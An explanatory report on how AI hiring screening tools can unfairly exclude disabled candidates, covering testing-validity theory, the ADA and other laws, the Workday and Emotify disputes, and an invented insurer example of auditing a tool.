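# Keeping automated hiring assessments valid for candidates who need accommodations

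## What an accommodation is for and what an AI screening tool measures

An AI screening tool is software that uses machine learning or a language model to score, rank or filter job candidates. Employers use these tools to rank CVs, score recorded interviews and run timed games and tests, often before any person has looked at the application. An accommodation is a change to how a test is presented, answered or scored that removes a barrier for a particular test-taker without changing which ability the test measures. Common examples are extra time, braille and a human reader.

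Most of what researchers know about accommodations comes from education. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, trace the work to the 1980s, when American researchers studied "nonstandard administrations" of university admissions tests: braille, large type and extended time. They compared the resulting scores with ordinary ones, asking among other things whether both were equally reliable and predicted later performance equally well. Hundreds of studies of school tests followed. An employer who gives a candidate extra time on an online reasoning game also needs to know whether the score means what an ordinary score would have meant. But applying the school research to hiring requires some care, because Rodriguez and Thurlow exclude employment tests from their chapter, and employers want to predict job performance,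 which school exams seldom have to do.

### Validity and the two kinds of skill

The field's reference text is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The current edition dates from 2014, and AERA and NCME have been inviting comments on a revision. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents asked for the revision to cover AI and automation.

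The opening chapter of the 2014 edition, *Validity*, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Validity therefore belongs to the inference someone draws from a score, and the chapter calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. For example, a vendor may have good evidence that its game ranks people by problem-solving ability but none that a low score predicts poor work in a particular office. Each inference needs its own support. If an employer uses scores in a way the developer's evidence does not cover, the chapter makes the employer responsible for supplying the evidence. A strong correlation with job performance is not ordinarily enough. The employer should also ask whether the measure of performance is sound, whether the test materials suit the full range of applicants, and whether the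 evidence holds up across groups.

A test's construct is the ability or trait it is meant to measure. *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Lovett, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of skill that a person needs to do well on a test. Target skills are the ones the test is designed to measure, and access skills are the ones a person needs in order to take the test at all. In one of Lovett's examples, a high school student with a significant visual impairment has to take a US history exam. Knowledge of history is the target skill, and seeing the print is an access skill. If the student struggles through the printed exam and scores badly, the school can't tell whether the cause was poor knowledge of history or difficulty seeing the print. The school therefore provides a reader so that the score reflects the student's knowledge of history.

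Lovett notes that access skills depend on requirements of the testing situation that can be changed. A history test, for example, does not have to be in small print. The same skill can be an access skill on one test and part of what another test is meant to measure. Lovett lists recall under time pressure as an access skill for a psychometrics exam, but an employer hiring an emergency dispatcher might need to measure speed.

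Construct-irrelevant variance is the name for differences in scores that come from anything other than the construct. A simple equation helps to keep track of it:

X = C + B + E

Here X is the candidate's score, C is the part due to the construct, B is the steady effect of a barrier or some other irrelevant factor, and E is random error. Classical test theory uses a shorter equation, X = T + E, in which T is called the "true score". This name is misleading because T includes B as well as C. Repeated testing does not average out a barrier that acts the same way every time. A candidate with low vision who plays the same cluttered visual game ten times may get ten similarly low scores, and the game will look very reliable.

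B can have causes other than disability. *Validity* gives the example of an employment test whose vocabulary is more complex than the job requires, which can disadvantage people still learning English. B can also arise in scoring, after the candidate has answered. When human judges mark essays, the chapter calls for evidence that they apply the intended criteria and ignore things such as handwriting. An AI screening tool replaces the judge with a model, so a candidate may record an answer without difficulty and still lose points in the scoring. A test can also leave out part of what it should measure, which the *Standards* call construct underrepresentation. For example, a test for claims work might cover arithmetic but not dealing with distressed callers.

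### Accommodation and modification

Measurement specialists use "adaptation" for any change that makes a test more accessible, whether or not it changes what the scores mean. NCME's *Assessment Glossary* divides adaptations into accommodations, which preserve the meaning of the scores, and modifications, which change it. In the 2014 *Standards*, accommodations are "adjustments that do not alter the assessed construct", and the resulting scores should be comparable enough to pool with ordinary ones. A modification alters the construct, so a score of 60 with it does not mean the same thing as a score of 60 without it.

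Changing a standard procedure can make scores more comparable. *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* (Tindal, 2025), a report on the main national survey of US school achievement, quotes the reasoning of the *Standards*. Testers standardize a procedure to give everyone the same opportunity to show where they stand on the construct. When a feature that troubles hardly anyone else stops a particular person from showing this, keeping that feature defeats the purpose.

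Whether a change is an accommodation or a modification depends on the construct the test measures. Having the questions read aloud is an accommodation on a history exam but a modification on a test of decoding printed words, because it replaces the skill being tested. An older rule of thumb classed changes to the testing occasion as accommodations and changes to the test itself as modifications. Kettler and Dembitzer, in *Fairness and Test Adaptations for Students With Functional Impairments*, question that rule and point to reliability and validity evidence instead. They have a good case, at least for hiring. Replacing a video interview with written answers looks drastic but may leave a measure of judgment intact, while lifting a time limit looks minor but removes speed from what the test measures.

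The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004), a review of accommodation policy in large school assessments, supports treating scores from the accommodated and unaccommodated versions of a test as equivalent if both versions measure the same construct and are equally difficult and precise. A later chapter, *Articulating Validation Arguments*, warns that any accommodation may undercorrect or overcorrect. In the equation, the aim is to bring B to zero, but undercorrection leaves it negative and overcorrection makes it positive.

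Lovett accepts the distinction in theory but finds that in practice people often do not know whether a change has preserved comparability. He therefore uses "accommodation" for both kinds of change and treats comparability as "always an empirical question", which can be a matter of degree as well as yes or no. This matters for an audit because a vendor's settings page may list a change as an "accommodation" before anyone has gathered evidence that it preserves comparability.

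Lovett also warns that an accommodated score may not generalize to situations where the accommodation is unavailable, and he gives future occupational performance as an example. This problem matters more in hiring than in school, so an employer has to consider whether the help in the test resembles the help available at work. If a candidate uses a screen reader (software that speaks the text on a screen) in the test and would use one at work, the accommodated test may well predict job performance better than the unaccommodated one.

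### What the tools take in and put out

The main kinds of tool differ in their raw material and in what they hand to the employer.

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | The text of a CV or application form, plus a job description | A yes or no, a score, or a place in a ranking |
| AI-scored recorded interview | Video or audio of answers to set questions, usually with a machine transcript | Ratings of skills or traits, often combined into one score |
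| Live AI interviewer | Speech in a real-time conversation | A transcript or report, sometimes with a pass mark |
| Game or timed test | Answers, clicks and response times | Scores for abilities or traits |
| Automated proctoring | Webcam, microphone and screen activity during a test | Alerts about suspected cheating |

According to *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), older CV rankers typically use keywords to estimate how well a CV matches a job description. A language model works from the whole text and needs very little setup. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each of fourteen models a job posting, a candidate profile and an instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a callback. It counted replies with neither word as failures and excluded them from the analysis. An employer using such a prompt would need a rule for handling these replies, because they would concern real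 applicants.

The form of a screening tool's output affects how sensitive it is to differences in qualifications. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compares yes-or-no decisions, scores from 0 to 100, choices between two CVs and rankings of four, and finds that the numerical scores were the most sensitive. But the same score meant different things from one model to the next, and a model could change a CV's score without changing its shortlist recommendation. An auditor therefore has to test the output that the employer acts on. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) alters the presentation of CVs while holding competence constant, and finds that a screener's validity and its stability under such changes are distinct properties. A ranker that moves a candidate down for a change of wording alone is adding construct-irrelevant variance.

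Recorded interviews give a scoring model far more material, because the software may analyse the candidate's face and voice as well as their words. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites research in which a headscarf or an object in the background changed the personality scores such systems gave.

A live AI interviewer can also converse with candidates. The one in *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) asked four spoken questions through an animated figure and could take turns and clarify in real time. This may help a candidate who misheard a question, but it also means that two candidates may not take quite the same test. Such systems are already used at scale. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) summarizes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that randomized 67,056 eligible applications, in which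 an AI interview raised the job-offer rate by 12% relative to a human interviewer. Some applicants refused the AI interview or had technical failures. The average gain across all applicants doesn't show how disabled candidates fared, and the experiment covered only one provider and one family of jobs.

A score's influence depends on when in the hiring process the employer uses it. *Better Together* (2025) reports two field experiments with AI interviews. In one, every candidate took the interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting report. In the other, applicants in the treatment group took the AI interview before any recruiter had reviewed them, and recruiters with thousands of applications could concentrate on people who had passed. The second arrangement gives the tool much more influence over whose applications recruiters review. Automated proctoring doesn't measure ability,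 but an alert can lead an employer to discard a valid score.

Several of these parts may come from different suppliers. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe pipelines in which a parser extracts facts from a CV, a separate algorithm ranks the results, and a threshold determines who goes forward. A parser that shows no bias on its own can still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranker and threshold. Testing each component alone will miss this, so an audit needs to follow candidates through the whole pipeline.

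### Two failures

A screening tool can screen out a capable candidate, an error that measurement specialists call a false negative. The US Department of Justice's guidance for employers, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, describes an applicant with a vision impairment who could work as a staff assistant in a school district but is passed over after doing poorly on a computer test that requires sight.

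A tool can also measure something other than the ability the job needs, whether or not the candidate has an accommodation. The same guidance warns that employers who judge skills by analyzing faces and voices may screen out qualified people with autism or speech impairments. If the software rewards smooth delivery, high scores may not reflect the needed ability either.

The failures often occur together, as they do in both of the Department's examples, but each can also occur alone. A typing test may accurately measure a candidate's slow typing and still exclude someone who would dictate every letter at work. An overgenerous accommodation can lift a candidate over the pass mark with a score that no longer reflects the construct, without penalizing anyone except perhaps the next candidate on the list.

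Accommodations cannot fix every unfair assessment. If a ranker marks down a CV because it mentions an award from a disability organization, extra time or a screen reader would not help the candidate, who will probably never learn what happened. The employer has to fix or replace the ranker. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 blind and low-vision job seekers, who reported that AI hiring systems misrepresented their professional identities. Seventeen interviews cannot establish how common this is, and Sharma and Molamohammadi describe disability bias in hiring tools as underexamined.

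### An invented insurer

To illustrate the methods, suppose an insurance company is hiring claims agents, who read policies and documents, decide whether a loss is covered, and explain the decision to customers by phone and in writing. The company, its tools, its candidates and all its figures are invented.

The insurer uses a language-model CV ranker, which takes in each CV with the job description and ranks the applicants. Candidates also play a timed reasoning game made up of short on-screen puzzles, then record video answers to set questions, which software scores. Scores on the game have a standard deviation of 10, so if they follow a bell curve, about two thirds of candidates score within 10 points of the average. An effect of 5 points is half a standard deviation.

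Take a candidate with low vision whose reasoning alone would earn 60 on the game. The small, fast-moving display costs her 8 points, so that, chance aside, she scores 52:

60 − 8 = 52

The barrier has cost her 0.8 of a standard deviation, enough to fail her if the pass mark is 55. Suppose the insurer lifts the time limit and she scores 66. The change has overcorrected by 6 points, but the insurer can't know that because it sees only the 52 and the 66. From one person's results, it can't tell how much of the 14-point gain came from removing the barrier and how much came from extra time that would have helped anybody. To separate the two, researchers give the same change to people without the disability and compare the gains. The difference is called the differential boost.

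## What the law requires an employer to show

In the United States, the insurer's candidate with low vision could challenge her treatment under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a 1990 federal law against disability discrimination. Its employment rules, most of which are in 42 U.S.C. § 12112, apply to state and local governments and to private employers with at least 15 employees. The rules protect a "qualified individual", meaning someone who can perform the essential functions of the job with or without a reasonable accommodation.

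### The Americans with Disabilities Act

Under paragraph (b)(5), an employer must make reasonable accommodations for the "known physical or mental limitations" of a qualified applicant, unless it can show that this would impose an undue hardship on its business. It also may not reject someone to avoid accommodating them. Because the duty covers only "known" limitations, the candidate usually has to ask for an accommodation, and she can ask only if she realizes in time that the tool will cause her trouble. If the insurer takes five days to answer requests but the link to its game expires after two, she cannot get an accommodation in time even if she asks immediately.

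The legal term "reasonable accommodation" is broader than "accommodation" as measurement specialists use it, because it can include changes to the construct a test measures. The law may therefore require an employer to change a test in a way that specialists would call a modification, or to drop the test for that candidate. Finding that a change alters the construct helps an auditor interpret the score, but it doesn't show that the employer may refuse the request.

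Paragraph (b)(6) covers tests and other selection criteria that screen out disabled people or tend to do so. An employer may use such a criterion only if the criterion, "as used by the covered entity", is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Like validity, this justification applies to a particular use, so a vendor's general study would not settle whether the insurer may reject claims agent candidates who score below 55. Section 12113, which sets out defenses, also requires the employer to show that a reasonable accommodation could not have solved the problem. Even if the insurer proves that claims agents need to reason well, it has no defense against the candidate with low vision if a larger, slower display would have let her score 60.

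Paragraph (b)(7) comes close to a legal definition of construct-irrelevant variance. When an applicant's disability impairs sensory, manual or speaking skills, the employer must choose and give tests "in the most effective manner" to ensure that the results reflect what the test claims to measure and not the impairment. The paragraph exempts tests that claim to measure those skills. An employer that used this exception by claiming that its game measures visual speed would have to show under (b)(6) that the job requires visual speed. Paragraph (b)(7) mentions only sensory, manual and speaking skills, so a candidate whose disability affects attention or the reading of social cues would probably do better to rely on (b)(5) and (b)(6).

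Under subsection (d), an employer may not require a medical examination before making a job offer, or ask whether an applicant has a disability or how severe it is. It may ask whether the applicant can perform job-related functions. After an offer, it may require a medical examination if all new employees have one and it keeps the results in separate, confidential files. A test that counts as a medical examination is therefore unlawful as a first screen, even if nobody fails it. This also makes auditing harder, because an employer can't simply ask every applicant about disability and compare the scores.

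| Provision | What the employer may have to show | What the audit has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(5), accommodation | It accommodated known limitations, or doing so would have caused undue hardship | Can candidates learn what the tool demands, ask for a change and get it before they are scored? |
| (b)(6), screening out | The criterion is job-related and necessary as this employer uses it, and no reasonable accommodation would have let the candidate meet it | Whom does the tool exclude at the employer's own pass mark, and does the job need what it measures? |
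| (b)(7), test results | Scores reflect the skill under test and not impaired senses, hands or speech | How far do scores depend on seeing, hearing, clicking or speaking? |
| (d), medical inquiries | The tool does not examine or ask about disability before an offer | Could a candidate's answers, response times or recordings reveal a disability? |

### Why one person can have a claim

The ADA does not require a disabled applicant to begin with statistics comparing groups. Claims that a neutral hiring practice harms a racial group or one sex usually do begin that way. Paragraph (b)(6) of the ADA covers a test that screens out "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities", so excluding one applicant can be enough.

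The difference matters in practice because group figures can look reassuring while a tool excludes someone unlawfully. Suppose 1,000 people play the insurer's game, 20 of whom have low vision. Of the other 980, 392 pass, a selection rate of 40%. Seven of the 20 pass, a rate of 35%. Dividing one rate by the other gives

0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875

The ratio of 0.875 is above the 80% mark used in the four-fifths rule, a common US rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact. But one of the 13 who failed is the candidate who would have scored 60 on her reasoning alone and lost 8 points because of the display, and the insurer can't answer her claim by citing the ratio.

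Pooling results across different disabilities can hide even more. The Department of Justice says a state agency that designs its hiring software to be fair to blind people can still break the law if the software treats autistic or epileptic candidates unfairly. A game with good audio might work well for blind candidates but not for some autistic or epileptic candidates, and an average across all disabled applicants would show neither effect.

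In an individual claim, the candidate still has to show that she was qualified and that the test excluded her because of her disability. If her reasoning alone would have earned her 48, she would have missed the pass mark of 55 even without the barrier, and her claim under (b)(6) would be much weaker. She might still complain that the insurer ignored her request for a different display. A pattern of failures among people who use screen magnifiers would also help her, because it is good evidence that the game "tends" to screen them out. But an employer can't treat the absence of a pattern as proof that every exclusion was lawful.

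### Federal guidance and enforcement

The Department of Justice enforces the ADA's employment rules against state and local governments, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces them against private employers. In May 2022, each agency published guidance on hiring technology, which they announced together in *Justice Department and EEOC Warn Against Disability Discrimination*.

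The Department's document, which is still online, advises employers to examine hiring technologies before use and regularly during use, and it holds them responsible for discriminatory tools bought from another company. It also warns about software that looks for applicants who resemble current successful employees. If an employer has rarely hired disabled people, the comparison group will include few of them. The Department suggests that employers tell applicants what technology they are using and how it will evaluate them, so that applicants can decide whether to ask for an accommodation. It also suggests making sure that asking doesn't hurt an applicant's chances. The guidance is not legally binding, and the Department may withdraw it at any time.

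For more detail, it refers readers to the EEOC's parallel document, which the EEOC has taken down. According to Cullen's *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (2025), the agency removed a number of AI documents from its website on 27 January 2025, after President Trump ordered a review of the previous administration's AI policies. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, lists the 2022 ADA document and its tips for workers among them. The National Law Review found that a page called "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" was still online, but that its links to the guidance no longer worked. An employer who saved a copy of the guidance can still learn from it, but shouldn't present it as the agency's current advice.

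The EEOC has also pulled back from enforcement. On 15 September 2025 it told its field offices to close all disparate impact investigations by the end of that month. These investigations examine complaints that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. The law firm Seyfarth, in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), reports that people whose charges rested on that theory alone received letters allowing them to sue, and that the agency cut the jobs of many of the statisticians and labor economists it would need for such cases. One woman whose charge the EEOC had closed sued the agency in October 2025. Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring.

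None of this changes section 12112, which only Congress can amend. A private employer is now less likely to face a federal investigation of its screening software, but a rejected candidate can still sue, and her lawyers will ask for the evidence an investigator would have wanted.

### California's rules

California has gone furthest in writing AI screening into its discrimination law. Its rules took effect on 1 October 2025 under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which applies to employers with five or more employees. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making". The rules therefore still apply when a recruiter approves the software's recommendations.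 The definition covers CV screening, the analysis of faces and voices in online interviews, and puzzles or games that measure skills, dexterity or reaction time.

Under the rules, measuring dexterity or reaction time may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and an employer may need to offer them an accommodation. A game or puzzle may also count as a medical inquiry under the rules if it is likely to elicit information about a disability. For example, a vendor may record a player's response times to judge how quickly she reasons, but the same data might show a tremor.

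The Council gives employers a strong reason to test their tools for bias, though it does not require them to. Evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant both to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defense. A court may consider the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, its results, and what the employer did about them. A test of last year's version on non-disabled volunteers would be weak evidence. If an employer discovers a barrier and leaves it in place, its own testing may supply the evidence for a claim against it.

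Employers must keep their records for four years, twice as long as before. These include selection criteria, the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to develop or customize it for that employer. Besides its final decisions, the insurer would have to keep the game's scores and settings, so it needs to know how soon its vendor deletes them. The same rules require employers to record applicants' race, sex and national origin but not disability, so a company could keep every required record and still be unable to compare disabled candidates with others.

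The rules also apply to vendors. Anyone who screens applicants on an employer's behalf is the employer's "agent", and the rules treat an agent as an employer.

### New York City and other jurisdictions

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of an AI hiring tool within the year before its use and a public summary of the results. It sets no level that a tool must reach, although it is often described as requiring tools to pass the audit. The audit compares selection or scoring rates only by sex, race and ethnicity, not by disability or age. The insurer could therefore publish an audit showing no disparities without anyone having checked whether a blind candidate can play its game.

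The law's only accommodation requirement is that employers tell candidates in advance that they will use an automated tool and explain how to request an alternative process or a reasonable accommodation. The city's rules do not require employers to offer the alternative process, but employers must still provide reasonable accommodations under the ADA and the city's human rights law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but the state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit.

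Mills also reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would require companies that use AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including discrimination based on disability. In 2025, amid pressure to rewrite the law, the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. An older Colorado law already bans disability discrimination. HR Dive reported that the state's civil rights agency received a complaint in March 2025 alleging that a HireVue video interview had disadvantaged a deaf employee of Intuit.

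The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers of this software will have to manage risks, document their data and meet EU accessibility requirements, and employers will have to arrange human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. Because dates have moved in both Colorado and the EU, an employer should check which duties apply when it uses a tool. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, except for narrow medical or safety purposes, has applied since February 2025. A separate EU directive from 2000 already prohibits disability discrimination in recruitment and requires reasonable accommodation.

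Canada has no general AI statute because its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025. Federal and provincial human rights laws require employers to accommodate disabled applicants up to the point of undue hardship. Since January 2026, Ontario has also required employers with 25 or more employees to disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Canadian HR Reporter's *Does your hiring AI comply with accessibility law, not just privacy law?* (2026) warns that "disclosure does not establish accessibility". A candidate who reads in an advertisement that software will assess her still doesn't know whether it works with her screen reader.

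### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case on AI screening concerns how far a vendor is responsible when its customers reject applicants. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters, he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's tools and got none of them. Some rejections allegedly came within hours.

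Mobley's lawyers argue that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, not that it would have employed him itself. In July 2024 the court let his disparate impact claims proceed, as Law and the Workplace explains in *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), but rejected his claims of intentional discrimination. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley, one of the few times the agency has entered AI litigation, according to Seyfarth.

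In the disability part of the case, the plaintiffs amended their complaint after an unfavorable order in early March 2026. HR Dive (2026) reports that they now allege Workday's tools used data points such as interruptions in employment and medical leave. A ranker that marks down a two-year employment gap could exclude someone who spent those years in treatment, even if its input never mentioned a disability. On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the claim that the software weeds out applicants through such "proxy indicators", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report. She also held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters.

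At this stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would break the law. Nobody has yet established that Workday's software penalizes employment gaps, and the company calls the claims false. It told Reuters that its technology looks "only at job qualifications" and not at traits such as disability, and that it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups. This reply does not fully answer the allegation, because an employment gap can look like a job qualification and also be a sign of past illness. A long absence might matter, though, in a job where skills date quickly. An auditor would have to find out how heavily the software weighs gaps when ranking candidates and whether gaps predict poor work in that job.

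The dispute has since turned to whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group. In September 2026 they asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and moved to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday argues that two different companies built the three features at issue, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. It describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of people in the age group.

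Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This makes it harder to infer from a rejection alone that the software caused it, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected anyway. But it doesn't show that the features had no effect. Showing that would require comparing how often similar applicants were rejected with and without the features, and Bot Mutiny notes that the filings give no count of applicants the software rejected.

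Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Refusing to certify a class would not decide whether the tools discriminated, and individual plaintiffs could still pursue their own claims. If features vary as much between customers as Workday says, a vendor's general bias test gives limited assurance about any one employer's settings. An employer that logs which feature and version scored each candidate can establish facts that the parties in this case still dispute.

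### The complaint about Emotify

On 6 October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Northern California affiliate asked the California Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring assessments. Their complaint centers on Emotify, a test of emotional intelligence. Criteria's *Emotify* describes the test's three parts. In Matching Faces, candidates must quickly identify the emotion on a person's face. In Emotional Ties, they predict the emotional consequences of everyday situations. In Emotions in Action, they read short scenarios and choose the best way to manage the emotions involved.

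The ACLU (2026) says that Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests used to diagnose autism and related conditions. It concludes from this resemblance that the test may screen out autistic people who could do the job, and that the test is probably a medical examination or disability-related inquiry, which neither California law nor the ADA allows before a conditional offer. The second argument could succeed even if autistic candidates scored as well as everyone else, because the ban applies regardless of how candidates score.

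*Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005) is a useful precedent for the second argument. A federal appeals court held that an employer had given a medical examination when it used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire about personality and mental health, to help decide promotions. The employer said it wanted to learn about personality traits and had not asked a psychologist to interpret the results. The court gave more weight to the fact that the questionnaire was designed, at least in part, to reveal mental illness. Criteria could answer that it designed Emotify for the workplace and that a game can resemble a clinical test without being one. California's rules may suit the ACLU better, since they depend on what a game is likely to reveal.

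Criteria does not appear to have replied publicly to the complaint, but its existing materials give some idea of its position. It recommends Emotify for jobs that need strong interpersonal skills, including customer service, and says it has validated the test extensively. Its *Guide to Accommodating Accessibility Requirements*, which is based on Australian law, advises that if an autistic candidate explains that they have difficulty perceiving emotional cues, the employer should leave out the emotional intelligence test and consider moving them to the next stage. In 2021 Criteria also announced plans with Specialisterne, an organization that helps autistic people find work, to collect data on how well its assessments predict autistic candidates' performance. Such data would help show whether a low Emotify score means the same for an autistic candidate as for anyone else.

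The guide's advice is sensible, but it protects only candidates who speak up. The guide makes the employer responsible for adjustments and recommends gathering documentation, such as a medical practitioner's note. An autistic applicant who doesn't know what the test involves, or doesn't want to disclose a diagnosis to a stranger, will take it and may fail. If the test is a medical examination, an employer that excuses those who ask still can't lawfully give it to everyone else before an offer.

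The answer to the screening-out argument depends on the job. Reading faces quickly may well matter to a receptionist in an emergency department. The insurer's claims agents need to recognize when a customer is upset, but they deal with customers by phone and in writing, so they never see their faces.

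## Separating the skills the job needs from the demands of the test

Whether an employer can justify a test like Emotify depends on whether the job involves reading faces, so an auditor has to study the job before the tool. The auditor starts with a job analysis, which is a study of what people in the job do and what skills the work takes. The auditor uses it to identify the essential functions, the duties an applicant must be able to perform to count as qualified under the ADA. The auditor then lists every demand the tool makes on a candidate. A demand is a target skill if an essential function requires it and the employer wants the tool to measure it. All other demands are access skills, including any that the vendor set out to measure but this job doesn't need.

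### Starting from the job

O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, is a convenient place to start for American jobs. O*NET OnLine's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators* lists tasks such as examining claims forms to determine coverage, interviewing or writing to claimants, and negotiating settlements. Every worker surveyed used the phone and email daily, and 93% wrote letters or memos daily. Virginia Career VIEW's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators* gives importance ratings for the same occupation, including 78 for oral expression and 75 for deductive reasoning.

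These profiles describe an occupation, which may differ from the job at a particular employer. O*NET's profile of adjusters lists assessing damaged property and attending trials, which the insurer's agents never do. The auditor should therefore watch some agents at work, read closed claims and ask supervisors what separates a good decision from a bad one. Disabled agents, if the insurer has any, are especially worth asking because they may do the same work by a different method.

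The profiles also mix what workers have to achieve with how most of them achieve it. Virginia Career VIEW gives near vision a rating of 72, the same as written expression. But a claims agent needs to find out what a policy says. Most agents read it on a screen at normal size, while an agent with low vision might enlarge the text or listen to it. An auditor who copied "near vision" into the list of target skills would be justifying the display that lowered the score of the insurer's candidate by 8 points. It is safer to describe each function by its result, such as "decide whether the policy covers the loss".

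The same reasoning applies to a test's format. *Pre-Employment Testing and the ADA* (Nester, 2000), a guide for employers, advises giving a reasoning test orally to an applicant who can't read because of dyslexia.

### The table of demands

*Keeping Score for All*, the National Academies review of school accommodations, has a useful model in its table for the national reading assessment. The table lists comprehension of written text as a target skill, and seeing the questions and hearing the directions as "ancillary" skills, another name for access skills. It lists decoding printed words and reading fluently as "not specified" because the designers had never said whether they wanted to measure them. As a result, a student with a visual impairment could certainly have large print, but nobody could say whether having the passage read aloud would give her fair access or replace part of the skill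 being tested.

The insurer's table covers its game and its recorded interview.

| Demand | Where the tool makes it | What the claims job needs | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Solving the game's puzzles | Applying a policy's terms to a loss | Target |
| Explaining a decision | Answering the interview questions | Telling customers why a claim succeeded or failed | Target |
| Reading speed | Taking in each puzzle before time runs out | Accurate reading, usually over hours or days | Probably access |
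| Reaction time | Earning bonus points for quick clicks | No task that depends on it | Access |
| Mouse control | Dragging shapes into place | Operating claims software by any workable method | Access |
| Seeing a small, moving display | Following the puzzles | Getting information from documents in any format | Access |
| Speech that a listener can follow | Being understood in the interview | Phone calls, possibly through a relay service or with more written work instead | Not settled |
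| Speech that software can transcribe | Getting an accurate transcript for scoring | None, since customers are people | Access |
| Eye contact | Looking at the camera | None, since customers phone or write | Access |

Clear speech takes up two rows because the job and the tool require different things. A customer can get used to an unfamiliar way of speaking and can ask the agent to repeat something. Transcription software may write down the wrong words, and the scoring model then scores an answer the candidate never gave. If the auditor had listed "clear speech" only once, as a target skill, the software's errors would have seemed justified because the job involves phone calls.

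The National Academies also show how to use such a table when interpreting a score. They treat an interpretation as an argument, with a claim, the data behind it and a general principle, or "warrant", that connects the two. In the insurer's case, the data is a score of 52, the warrant is that people who reason well solve more puzzles, and the claim is that this candidate reasons too poorly for the job. Each access skill in the table provides a possible alternative explanation. She may have scored 52 because she couldn't follow the display, which would be much more likely if she has low vision. High scores can have alternative explanations too. Someone who plays a lot of video games might do well for reasons unrelated to insurance claims.

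### When speed is part of the job

Whether a demand is a target skill or an access skill can depend on the job. Speed is the most important example because so many screening tests have time limits. Stretch and Osborne (2005), in *Extended Time Test Accommodation*, point out that doctors training for emergency medicine must make accurate decisions under severe time pressure, so a valid assessment of them needs time limits, but they doubt that it matters whether a chemistry student takes one minute or three to answer a question.

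Like the doctor, an emergency dispatcher has to work quickly, because a correct decision that comes five minutes late may be useless. O*NET OnLine's *Public Safety Telecommunicators* rates the importance of giving callers emergency medical instructions at 99 out of 100, and that of setting priorities and sending out units at 96. A claims agent, by contrast, may spend a morning on a difficult policy and still have done the job well.

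O*NET's survey question about time pressure measures how often workers face strict deadlines, not how short those deadlines are. According to the survey, 62% of claims adjusters and 60% of dispatchers face strict deadlines every day, but an adjuster's deadline may be the end of the week. An auditor who relied on those two percentages would wrongly conclude that speed matters equally in both jobs.

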